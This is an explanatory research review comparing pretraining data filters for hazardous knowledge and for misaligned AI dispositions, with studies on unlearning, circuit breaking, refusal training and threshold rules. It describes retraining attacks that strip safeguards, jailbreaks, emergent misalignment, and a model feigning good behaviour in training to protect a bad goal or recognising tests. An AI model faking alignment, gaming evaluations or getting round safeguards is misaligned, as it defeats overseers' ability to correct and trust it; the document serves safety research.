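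Better-targeted post-training could probably close more of the gap. The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used mostly dealt with toxicity and dangerous requests from users, while their questions are about deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour by the AI. They blame this mismatch for the fact that post-training made the best base models worse. The model that saw good examples in an extra final stage went from choosing the misaligned option 0.9% of the time to 15.2%. They also tested OLMo 3 7B, an openly developed model whose post-training recipe they had copied except for the reinforcement learning. Without a system prompt, it chose the misaligned option 15% of the time. Its pretraining was also different, so post-training alone may not explain the lower rate.

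The timing of the bad examples mattered more than their number. After post-training, the model that saw them throughout training chose the misaligned option 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model that never saw them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues argued for toxicity. But models that saw the bad examples only in midtraining or later still chose the misaligned option about 45% of the time after post-training, although they had seen only about a tenth as many as the model exposed throughout. A developer who can check only part of the data for examples of misaligned AI should therefore probably check the midtraining data. However, these examples made up about 1% of the midtraining text, much more than a working filter would miss.

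The case that post-training can correct what a filter misses is stronger for toxicity. After DPO, the model that Li and colleagues trained on 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the one they trained without any.

### Whether the correction lasts

Post-training might correct a disposition only temporarily. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that language models resist further training and tend to return to behaviour they learned in pretraining, a property called elasticity. If elasticity is strong, a company that fine-tunes a model on its invoices could bring back a disposition the developer had trained away.

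Tice and colleagues looked for this effect by training their post-trained models on another 1.86 million conversations, about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Afterwards, the models generally made misaligned choices about as often as they had at the end of post-training. The researchers had earlier reported that ordinary fine-tuning pulled models back towards their base rates, but they dropped the claim when a larger test didn't support it.

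The new result is reassuring for models of this size, because a full return to the base rate would have raised the unfiltered model's rate by about ten points, enough to see easily. It doesn't rule out elasticity in larger models. Tice and colleagues think the evidence from Ji and colleagues suggests that pretraining has more influence as model size and the amount of data grow, and the models Tice and colleagues tested are far smaller than those people use. They also did not test whether the correction survives reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training at leading developers.

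Tice and colleagues also tested whether pretraining data protects models against harmful fine-tuning. They trained their four main models (unfiltered, filtered, and with good or bad examples throughout) on conversations in which an assistant gives bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four developed emergent misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, for instance, the filtered model argued that men should hold most decision-making power. The rates differed between models, but no kind of pretraining data consistently protected better than the others.

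A disposition filter therefore does little to stop someone who deliberately trains a model to misbehave. Raising the filter's recall wouldn't help, because even the model pretrained on almost no text about AI misbehaved after such training. The documents the filter misses matter mainly for people who use the model roughly as the developer released it, who are also the people post-training works for.

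### Why later training hides facts

A developer may discover during testing that the model has learned a dangerous fact from a laboratory protocol the filter missed. Retraining from scratch on cleaner data would solve the problem but cost about as much as the original run. The cheaper options are refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge from the finished model.

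Refusal training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts its weights (the numbers that make up the model) until it is likely to refuse. The model only needs to recognise such requests and refuse them. Nothing in the training rewards it for losing the information requested, so that information stays in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which describes fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. The model can still give the answer if someone gets past the wrapper with a disguised request or removes it with further training.

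Unlearning works on the model's internal activity as well as its answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Record the model's internal activity as it reads harmful text and harmless text.
2. Train small additions to the weights so that harmful text now produces activity at right angles to the original.
3. At the same time, keep the activity for harmless text as close to the original as possible.

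Circuit breaking scrambles how the model processes a subject, and it works well in ordinary tests. On multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge, models with circuit breaking scored lower than models trained on filtered data. But the scrambling does not delete the underlying knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether safeguards had erased knowledge or only suppressed it. They trained the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to that knowledge. Such text can't restore an erased fact, because the model would have to relearn it from a document that states it. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores for proxy knowledge didn't change. The circuit-broken model must still have contained the missing answers, since the new text hadn't taught them.

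Even if nobody attacks the model, a hospital or software company could unknowingly remove the circuit-breaking safeguard by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

### How long a filter's protection lasts

Deliberate retraining is a harder test because it gives the model the material that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards for open-weight models failed within several hundred steps (updates of the model's weights) of such training, and often within a few dozen. Their filtered models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards they compared lasted.

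The model showed this resistance even though the filter missed some documents. At 6.9 billion parameters, the missed documents did not help the attacker enough to undo the protection quickly. The same number of misses might help more in a larger model that needs fewer examples to learn.

O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much security 10,000 steps provides. Someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands at little extra cost, and 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. They point out that other attacks might work better than theirs. One attack that altered the models' internal activity was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, though not on the cloze test, and may have helped the models guess from the form of the options.

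O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker may be getting good data. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, from which O'Brien and colleagues infer that a suitable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. This estimate is a loose guide, because part of the $200,000 paid for test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Genuinely dangerous material may be harder to collect than the proxy material in WMDP, but nobody has established how the effort of collecting it relates to the damage it does.

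Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning on medical knowledge. Their unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on medical text towards a random direction while preserving its activity on other text. They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took in models with 1.8 billion parameters, relative to the unlearned model.

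| Safeguard | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering with removal | 13 |

Before this training, the unlearned model appeared to have by far the least medical knowledge, with a loss on medical text three times that of the model with token removal. Its loss then fell steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. A developer who tested the models only before this training would have ranked them in the wrong order.

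Document filtering did much worse in Rathi and Radford's study than in the study by O'Brien and colleagues. Its effect withstood further training only one and a half times as long as that of unlearning, compared with more than ten times as long in the other study. The two studies used different unlearning methods, and Rathi and Radford measured how long the model took to catch up fully with an unfiltered one. But part of the explanation is probably that their document filter left medical passages in many of the documents it kept, so the model already knew some medicine when the further training began. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and their target was a narrower and rarer subject.

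If this explanation is right, misses in a knowledge filter let the model learn some of the unwanted material and also make the rest easier to restore. The comparison can't prove this, because token filtering and document filtering differ in more than recall, but it is a reason to test how easily the model recovers the material, as well as its initial scores, when choosing a threshold.

Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less further training to recover, as a proportion of their pretraining. This proportion fell for every safeguard, but most steeply for unlearning. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore grows with model size, even though filtering offers less protection relative to the amount of pretraining.

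Another possible repair is to bury a fact the filter missed under false ones. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite their collection of biology papers in two versions, one with errors only experts would notice and one that was wildly wrong, and mixed these documents into midtraining. This seemed to slow relearning slightly but had no convincing benefit over filtering alone. It also often raised filtered models' scores on tests of proxy knowledge. False documents can't teach true answers, so the researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. They also think that scattered errors are unlikely to give a model a coherent false belief.

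Hiding a fact may still be good enough for a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, where users can't change the weights and the developer can monitor what they ask. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking and filtering work well together. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt often helped filtered models answer more questions, and adding circuit breaking prevented this. A developer who discovers that the filter missed something can therefore add other safeguards to a closed model and perhaps retrain it later, but has no reliable way to correct the copies that other people hold once the weights are published.

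### Why filtering for harmfulness gives less protection

How well filtering protects against retraining seems to depend on what the filter removes. Maini and colleagues filtered harmful text in general, and their models showed no consistent resistance when O'Brien and colleagues attacked them. This fits Tice and colleagues' result on emergent misalignment.

To teach a model a fact it lacks, an attacker must supply the fact and enough related material for the model to use it. Getting the model to comply with harmful requests takes only examples of compliance, because the model can already follow instructions and can apply that ability to requests it would previously have refused. A filter can make the material for teaching the fact scarce, but not the examples of compliance.

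Two separate studies found that filtering does not make a model's dispositions tamper-resistant, while two found that it does this for knowledge, at least to some degree. These studies used different models, filters and tests.

### Putting useful knowledge back

A knowledge filter that removes too much leaves a model without information that doctors, biologists or students may need. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release the filtered model to the public and, for trusted users, train a copy on the missing material. They expect this extra training to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

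They infer this from their finding that filtering works best when it starts early. But that experiment doesn't test adding removed text back. They trained their models on unfiltered text first and then on filtered text, whereas a developer who wants to restore knowledge would do the reverse.

Their recovery tests are better evidence. With enough further training on medical papers, every filtered model came to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered one, so this kind of over-removal is reversible. But the same tests measure how much training an attacker would need to undo the filter. If undoing token removal takes an attacker 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, it takes a well-meaning developer 13 times as many too. A filter that gives more protection therefore also takes more training to correct when it removes too much.

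The developer does have a large advantage because it already holds the deleted documents. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. If those were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, well over a hundred times as many as the researchers used in their longest attack. A developer can also afford to train on that much text. The size of this advantage depends on how easily someone else could assemble a similar collection.

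A developer can also supply the missing knowledge without training, by putting documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version, where the filtered models did well.

O'Brien and colleagues see this as an opportunity for closed models. A developer could connect the filtered model to a database of dual-use biology only when a trusted researcher is using the model. If the filter had mistakenly removed harmless virology papers, the researcher could still use them through the database. The developer could also correct the database at any time, which is much easier than correcting the model.

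The open-book test doesn't show that a database would fully replace what a model learns in pretraining. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could answer them by finding the right sentence. Planning an experiment takes background knowledge that no single abstract contains. Rathi and Radford's much smaller filtered models repeated medical words from a question but almost always used them incorrectly. A more capable model given many documents might do better, but the test provides little evidence either way.

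An attacker who controls the prompt can do anything with documents that a trusted researcher can. With an open-weight model, nobody can restrict the database to trusted users. The same applies to a closed model that can search the web, unless the developer limits what it retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little here, because the person could read the same pages, though not necessarily understand them.

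Circuit breaking partly fills this gap by making it harder for the models to use the abstracts. It would presumably also stop a trusted researcher from using the database, so a developer who wanted both this protection and access for researchers would need two versions of the model. None of the safeguards, alone or combined, withstood further training followed by the open-book test.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help even if very capable models could learn a subject from documents in the prompt. A model without the background knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length before answering, and its written reasoning would give the developer's monitoring software more to detect. This is plausible for a closed model, but an attacker can run an open-weight model without the monitoring.

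### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Over-removal could also make a model harder to control, because a model that knows nothing about a subject might have trouble recognising questions about it and so learning to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer other questions normally. They then tried questions that the models hadn't seen in this training, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

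The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but did not refuse other questions notably more often. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Whether document filtering fails may depend on how the developer teaches refusal. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. This time the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary questions and was only slightly behind the unfiltered model on health questions.

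Rathi and Radford think the model trained with token removal learns to refuse by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This might also explain the trouble with document filtering, which left enough medical passages in the corpus to make that difference less clear.

This kind of refusal is crude, though. Rathi and Radford tested whether a simple classifier could use the internal activity of their smallest models to tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. The classifier did substantially worse with token-filtered models than with unfiltered or document-filtered ones, although all the models could separate medicine from other subjects about equally well. A developer who removes all of virology may be able to get the model to refuse every question about viruses. Getting it to refuse questions about enhancing a virus but still explain how a vaccine works would be much harder,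 and the filtering would also have removed the knowledge needed to explain the vaccine.

A knowledge filter that removes too much makes the model less useful, but not necessarily harder to control. The developer can restore the knowledge for selected users and have the model decline questions on the subject from users who haven't been given it.

### Restoring what a disposition filter removes

The same approach doesn't carry over easily to toxicity, because the words in an abusive message still appear in the training data after toxic text is removed. Rathi and Radford give this as the reason their results on refusal are compatible with earlier findings that filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity.

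Those earlier findings also suggest that a modest amount of later training doesn't fully repair the damage from filtering. Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered models were still slightly worse at recognising toxicity after fine-tuning on labelled examples, and DPO was less effective on the model that Li and colleagues pretrained without 4chan text.

A developer could try a larger correction by putting the deleted text back late in training, with labels or explanations. Security is no reason to avoid this, because a toxic forum thread isn't dangerous in the way a weapons protocol is. Maini and colleagues got good results from rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it, but they did so during pretraining, so their results don't show whether a model trained only on clean text can catch up later.

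For text about AI, there is direct evidence that correction late in training can work. When Tice and colleagues gave their filtered model the extra final stage with good examples, its rate of misaligned choices fell from 31% to 3%. After post-training, the rate without a system prompt was 12%, compared with 31% for the filtered model without the extra stage. The extra stage was less than 0.2% as long as the training before it.

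Tice and colleagues measured what the models chose to do in test scenarios, which isn't quite what Longpre and colleagues measured. A model might learn to choose well in such scenarios and still be bad at spotting deception in another AI's work. Tice and colleagues did not test that ability, which matters if developers want to use the model as a monitor.

The filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, but post-training also removed most of these differences.

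Finally, a disposition filter that works by topic also deletes ordinary information, such as articles on neural networks. This loss barely affected scores on the general benchmarks used by Tice and colleagues. A developer could restore the information, like any other knowledge, by adding the articles in midtraining. Some of the articles would contain the portrayals of AI that the filter was meant to catch, so the developer would need to screen them with a more precise filter.

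### The four errors compared

| Error | What later training can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition filter misses a document | Post-training reduces the effect, which seems to stay reduced after ordinary fine-tuning. Good examples reduce it much further. | Stop someone from training the model to misbehave. A perfect filter wouldn't stop this either. |
| Knowledge filter misses a document | Refusal training and unlearning hide the fact, which may be enough for a closed model with other safeguards. | Reliably erase the fact. Anyone with an open-weight model may be able to recover it. |
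| Disposition filter removes too much | Late training can supply examples of good behaviour and restore ordinary information. | Fully restore the ability to recognise toxicity, at least with the modest fine-tuning tested so far. |
| Knowledge filter removes too much | The developer can retrain a copy on the deleted text or supply documents in the prompt. | Keep the same methods from working for an attacker who controls the weights or the prompt. |

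## Whether the two filters should use different thresholds

The effect of missing a weapons document is usually harder to correct than that of missing a story about a scheming AI, which suggests that the knowledge filter should be stricter. A simple rule that weighs the harm from each kind of filtering error shows how much stricter it should be, and when the disposition filter should be stricter instead.

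### A rule for deleting a document

Suppose a document has probability *p* of being harmful. Keeping it has an expected cost of *pM*, where *M* is the cost of a miss. Deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*, where *R* is the cost of over-removal. Deleting is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

Only lasting damage should count, so *M* and *R* are each the initial damage multiplied by the share that later training can't repair. The numbers below are invented, and their unit doesn't matter because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *M* to *R*.

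| Filter | Initial cost of a miss | Share repaired | *M* | Initial cost of over-removal | Share repaired | *R* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 100 | 10% | 90 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1/91, about 0.011 |
| Disposition | 10 | 70% | 3 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1/4 |

With these weights on the filter's errors, a developer should be willing to delete up to 90 harmless documents to catch one more hazardous one, but only three to catch one more that teaches bad behaviour. The table applies the weights to the invented corpus of 10,000 documents from the start. It gives the weighted total of the filter's errors at each setting, first as if the 200 harmful documents contained weapons knowledge and then as if they taught bad behaviour.

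| Remove if score is above | Misses | Over-removals | Total cost, knowledge | Total cost, disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 9,005 | 305 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 3,660 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 784 | 1,144 | 796 |

The same scorer should use a threshold of 0.1 for hazardous knowledge, which gives 98% recall and 20% precision, and 0.5 for harmful dispositions, which gives 80% recall and 73% precision.

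The rule also favours keeping a document when the filter's label is a doubtful sign of harm, because *p* is the probability that the document does harm, not the probability that it matches the filter's description. Suppose only 30% of the documents that portray misaligned AI actually make a model behave worse. A document with an 80% chance of being such a portrayal then has a *p* of 0.24, which is just below 1/4, so the developer should keep it. The probabilities of a match and of harm are usually closer for weapons text.

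### When the order reverses

The disposition filter should be stricter than the knowledge filter whenever its ratio of *M* to *R* is higher. The next table varies the invented inputs one at a time.

| Change | Knowledge threshold | Disposition threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| Later safeguards prevent 98% of the harm from a missed weapons document, not 10% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Post-training repairs none of the harm from a missed disposition document | 0.011 | 0.09 |
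| A missed disposition document initially costs 400, not 10 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Deleting a harmless biology document initially costs 80, not 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The second row describes a closed model whose developer screens requests and blocks dangerous answers. The order reverses once these safeguards prevent more than 97% of the harm. That standard is demanding, and Rathi and Radford point out that cheap jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) have defeated even the classifiers that guard leading closed models. But a missed document also matters less if people can get the same help from another developer's model. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that open-weight models tended to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so one developer's strict filter may only delay access to a fact.

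The order of the two thresholds reverses if the disposition fully survives post-training and there are also good safeguards against misuse. Persistence alone doesn't reverse it. If the safeguards prevent 95% of the harm from a missed weapons document, the knowledge threshold rises to 0.17, above the 0.09 for the persistent disposition.

Severity could also reverse the order. Tice and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model acquires a bad goal early in post-training, recognises that it is in training, and feigns good behaviour to protect the goal. Post-training would then seem to work without removing the goal. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a model that starts post-training with better tendencies might be less likely to do this. If a few missed documents could tip a powerful model into such behaviour, a cost of 400 might be too low, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest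 that they could.

How much over-removal hurts a model probably depends on the developer's computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested common filters for language, repetition and quality, which kept between 13% and about half of the text. With enough computation, training on the unfiltered pool gave the best results. This is only indirect evidence about harm filters, which remove far less, but it suggests that discarding useful text hurts the largest developers most. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic and expect large models to recover ordinary knowledge from the remaining text.

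For some toxic text, *M* may even be negative, because pretraining on it seems to make post-training work better. Under the rule, no classifier score would then be high enough to justify deleting that text.

### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a real probability, but most classifiers don't provide one. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the documents that score 0.3 are harmful. In the invented corpus, only about 5% of the documents that scored between 0.1 and 0.5 were harmful, so those scores were much too high.

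The published thresholds give one more reason not to compare scores from different classifiers. If the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used were a calibrated probability, it would imply that a miss is about 94 times as bad as an over-removal. Read the same way, the 0.939 that Chen and colleagues used would imply that an over-removal is about 15 times as bad as a miss, and it is hard to believe that a company worried about CBRN weapons holds that view. Both filters target weapons knowledge, so the difference between their thresholds isn't evidence that a filter for dispositions needs a different one. The invented costs give a threshold close to 0.0105 only by coincidence.

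Classifiers are often badly calibrated because developers train them on a much higher proportion of harmful text than a real corpus contains. Rathi and Radford trained theirs on equal numbers of medical and other tokens. Suppose a classifier trained this way is well calibrated on its training mix, but only 1% of the real corpus is harmful. The odds of harm are then 99 times lower than the score implies, so a score of 0.52 means a true probability of about 1/91. A threshold of 0.52 looks moderate but could therefore be as strict as the one the invented costs require for weapons text.

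A classifier can also get every label right and still rank documents badly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies whether some fine-tuning examples contribute more than others to emergent misalignment, and uses the safety classifier WildGuard as one measure of harmfulness. WildGuard correctly labelled every example as harmful, but the researchers warn that its probabilities were not calibrated for the task.

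Style may affect scores too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that style could make the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, reverse its decision on about 7% of the documents they evaluated and admit text it would otherwise have excluded. That classifier filters for quality, but a harm filter with the same weakness might pass a dangerous page because the page reads like an encyclopaedia.

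Developers can label a random sample of documents from each range of scores instead of relying on the scores themselves. If one in 20 of the sampled documents from a range is harmful, the developer can apply the rule to the whole range with *p* = 0.05. This is difficult for the knowledge filter because estimating a rate near one in 91 takes thousands of labels, and for the disposition filter because the labels themselves are doubtful.

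A more basic problem is that the harm from missed documents isn't proportional to their number. In the earlier example of a hazardous fact stated in 50 documents, raising recall from 90% to 91% increases the chance of removing every copy by only 0.4 percentage points, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases it by 24 points. If a model can learn the fact from a single copy, deleting all the others achieves nothing. A moderately strict knowledge filter can therefore lose most of the useful text that a very strict one would, for very little benefit.

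The harm from over-removal also depends on how many similar documents remain. Deleting one of a thousand introductions to virology does almost no damage, but deleting the last one might remove the subject from the model. A developer should therefore apply the rule to groups of documents on the same subject, and train small models at a few settings to check the result.

### Three positions on thresholds

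One position is that the knowledge filter should run at high recall and the disposition filter at higher precision. This follows if, as O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize, models learn facts from a few documents and propensities from many. The worked example also supports this position, but only because its invented penalties for errors reflect the same view.

The main difficulty is that a strict knowledge filter may not be worthwhile for a very capable model, which could work out some of the missing facts from general chemistry and biology or look them up with a search tool. Preventing that might mean removing so much science that the model would be much less useful to researchers. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use subjects, but still consider it the safer option while post-training safeguards are so easy to remove.

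That reply is convincing for open-weight models, which have no other lasting protection. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues offer a different reply. If a model still lacks an ability after many kinds of retraining, its developer has strong evidence that the ability isn't hidden in the weights. The developer could use this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. But the safety case would also have to cover what the model can do with documents it retrieves.

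Someone could instead argue for high recall on both targets. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filters for misalignment, and Chen and colleagues suggest removing research that describes effective ways to scheme or sabotage. This argument is strongest if post-training only hides bad dispositions, because the developer might then be unable to correct them later.

However, a strict filter may miss what causes the behaviour. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers prompted a model to include harmful actions in synthetic records of AI agents at work, then fine-tuned other models on the records. Removing those actions didn't remove the resulting misalignment, so the researchers think the tendency was spread through the rest of the data, perhaps in the choice or order of tools. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a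 related failure, in which fine-tuning on answers that were appropriate in their original context made models give unsafe answers elsewhere. There would be no reason for a filter that scores each example separately to delete any of those appropriate answers.

Both studies concern fine-tuning, where a small dataset can have a large effect, and web text doesn't come from a single model with a hidden tendency. Supporters of strict filtering can also reply that better classifiers would help. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) improved a classifier's recall of problematic data by adding signals that predict how training data will change a model's behaviour. It then tested the method on 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed content moderation. On an automated audit of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, misalignment rose by 0.13 after training on all the conversations, 0.21 after training on a random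 half, 0.12 after filtering with an ordinary classifier, and 0.09 after filtering with the improved one.

The differences between the filters are small, and the most important result may be that deleting a random half of the data was worse than deleting nothing, both on this audit and for three of the four models that took a multiple-choice test. If pretraining works in a similar way, an imprecise disposition filter could make behaviour worse as well as waste useful text. This supports better targeting more than it supports high recall.

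The remaining position is to do little or no disposition filtering and add good examples instead. Tice and colleagues come closest to it, because adding examples improved their models far more than filtering did. They still see a role for filtering, and suggest deleting only especially harmful material while adding good examples and putting existing discussion of misalignment into a better context.

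A developer who takes this approach shouldn't rely on the usual quality filter to remove the worst text. One quality filter that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that other filters had classed as harmful.

The main evidence against relying on good examples comes from OpenAI researchers, who found that the benefits largely disappeared on realistic tests after reasoning training. They also say such documents might teach a model to recognise when someone is testing it, which would improve its scores without improving its behaviour. One of their examples, a film outline about an AI monitor in a data centre, mentions "untrusted monitoring", a real safety technique in which one possibly misaligned model checks another's work.

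These results don't support filtering, though, because the model trained on bad examples did no worse on average. If neither kind of document has much effect, the developer should choose the cheaper measure, adding documents. The concern about test awareness is more serious, but a developer can reduce it by writing examples that don't describe how oversight works.

For an open-weight model, the best-supported choice is a strict knowledge filter, a disposition filter that removes only extreme or narrowly defined material, and good examples. For a closed model, the case for a strict knowledge filter depends much more on how well the model's other safeguards work.

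### Alternatives to deletion

Developers can treat a borderline document in ways that fall between deleting it and training on all of it, such as rewriting it. A false alarm then does less damage, which justifies a lower threshold. If rewriting a harmless document did a fifth as much damage as deleting it, *R* would fall from 1 to 0.2, and the disposition threshold in the worked example would fall from 1/4 to 1/16. This assumes that rewriting removes the harm as completely as deletion does.

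Masking tokens works best for hazardous knowledge. If one page of a long political history describes a production method, the developer can mask that page and keep the rest. For the most dangerous material, removing the tokens from the input is safer than loss masking alone. Masking is less promising for harmful dispositions, because an insult doesn't depend on one word and a story about a deceptive AI may consist entirely of ordinary sentences.

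Conditional training marks each document's quality with a special token, much like the warning tags that Maini and colleagues put on unsafe passages. When people use the model, the developer supplies the token for good text. This method suits toxicity but not weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues point out that the model still learns the harmful facts, so a jailbreak might extract them. With an open-weight model, anyone could supply the token for bad text.

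Rewriting also suits dispositions best, because it can change a document's stance and keep its useful information. Tice and colleagues connect rewriting with inoculation prompting, in which developers give a model an explicit context for bad behaviour during training so that the behaviour doesn't generalise. For weapons text, a rewrite helps only if it omits the method, because a careful summary of a dangerous protocol could be easier to use than the original.

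Gradient routing confines what a model learns from selected data to parameters that the developer can later remove. A version for reinforcement learning, described in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model two small sets of additional weights, called "retain" and "forget".
2. When a detector finds an example of unintended behaviour, leave the retain weights unchanged and double the update to the forget weights. Doubling keeps the overall pressure to learn about the same.
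3. Run the finished model without the forget weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies a related method, called GRAM, to knowledge. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, along with separate collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They could then remove the module for one subject without training a new model. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results closely matched those of filtering the data.

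GRAM could make over-removal much less damaging. If the classifier wrongly sends a harmless virology paper to the virology module, an approved researcher can still use what the model learned from it. A developer who publishes the weights would have to leave the module out, since anyone who received it could switch it on.

Routing might also reduce the harm from text that the classifier misses. Rathi and Radford note that a model could in principle learn from imperfect labels that such text belongs in a module too. Routing is harder to apply to dispositions in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, where a detector can look for a particular act such as cheating on a test. A web page rarely contains such a clear example of the behavior the developer wants to prevent.

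### Filters as tools for censorship

In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for making AI safer also give censors better tools. They compare pretraining filters with post-training and with controls on a finished model, such as hidden instructions. Filters take the most computation and require access to the whole training process, but they change the model most deeply. A model can't discuss an event missing from its training data unless someone supplies the information later.

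Chinese companies reportedly filter politically sensitive material from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Censorship can also enter a model without the developer's knowledge. Western models have given censored answers in Simplified Chinese, apparently because government control shaped the text available in that language.

Tamper resistance makes the problem worse. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view in which jailbreaks give people some protection against censorship, much as VPNs let them get around blocked websites. Filtering removes that protection, since a filter that can stop users from recovering a method for making nerve agents can also stop them from recovering the history of a massacre.

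One reply is that governments don't need safety research to censor AI. They can ban foreign models, and companies were using keyword lists long before anyone filtered for CBRN. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the first point and don't want alignment research to stop. But keyword lists are bad at identifying viewpoints, and better classifiers would make it easier to remove an opinion without removing the whole subject. Research on disposition filters aims to recognise attitudes, so it is probably more useful to a censor than research on filters for laboratory protocols.

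This is another reason to prefer precision for dispositions. A filter for "harmful attitudes" can easily become a filter for unpopular ones, so its target should be narrow and written down. Low precision in a knowledge filter can also cause political damage. A strict chemical weapons filter might delete news reports about a gas attack that a government denies. If the lasting harm from losing such a report is 10 instead of 1, the threshold in the worked example rises from 0.011 to 0.1. A developer could therefore use a higher threshold for journalism and history and mask any passages that describe production methods.

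Ball and Hackemann also want developers to disclose information about their methods and data, at least to independent auditors. The two filters need different kinds of disclosure. A developer has little security reason to hide a toxicity filter's rules, its threshold or a sample of what it removed. Tice and colleagues released the corpora they had filtered for text about AI, so other researchers can examine their choices. A collection of deleted weapons documents is too dangerous to publish, but under complete secrecy a developer could hide political deletions among them. Auditors could inspect random samples of the deleted documents in confidence and report, by language and subject, how many were unrelated to weapons.

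Audits won't help if the developer or the government is the censor. Ball and Hackemann therefore call for tests that detect missing information using only a model's answers, and for enough competing models that people can compare their answers. Existing tests cover only a few countries and topics.

### Documents that both filters flag

A document can be worth removing even if it falls below both thresholds. Suppose a manifesto has a 0.6% chance of containing hazardous knowledge and a 20% chance of teaching bad behaviour. Neither figure reaches its threshold in the worked example (1.1% and 25%). But the expected loss from keeping the manifesto is 0.006 × 90 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.14. If the two risks are independent, it has about an 80% chance of being harmless in both respects, so the expected loss from deleting it is about 0.8. The developer should therefore delete it, but two separate filters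 would keep it.

Rewriting could be better still, lowering the expected loss to 0.54 if it removed the bad influence but left any hazardous facts in place. It would be a mistake if the chance of hazardous knowledge were 5%, because that risk alone would add 4.5 to the expected loss. So the developer should check the knowledge score first and delete or mask the document if that score is too high, even if its author condemns weapons. If only the disposition score is high, the developer can rewrite or tag the document, and should run any rewritten version through the knowledge filter again.

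The developer should check safety research in the same order. If one section of a paper explains how to evade a particular monitoring system, the developer can mask that section and keep the rest. Synthetic examples of good behavior should be checked for such details too, since a story about an honest AI can reveal as much about the monitoring system as a story about a dishonest one.
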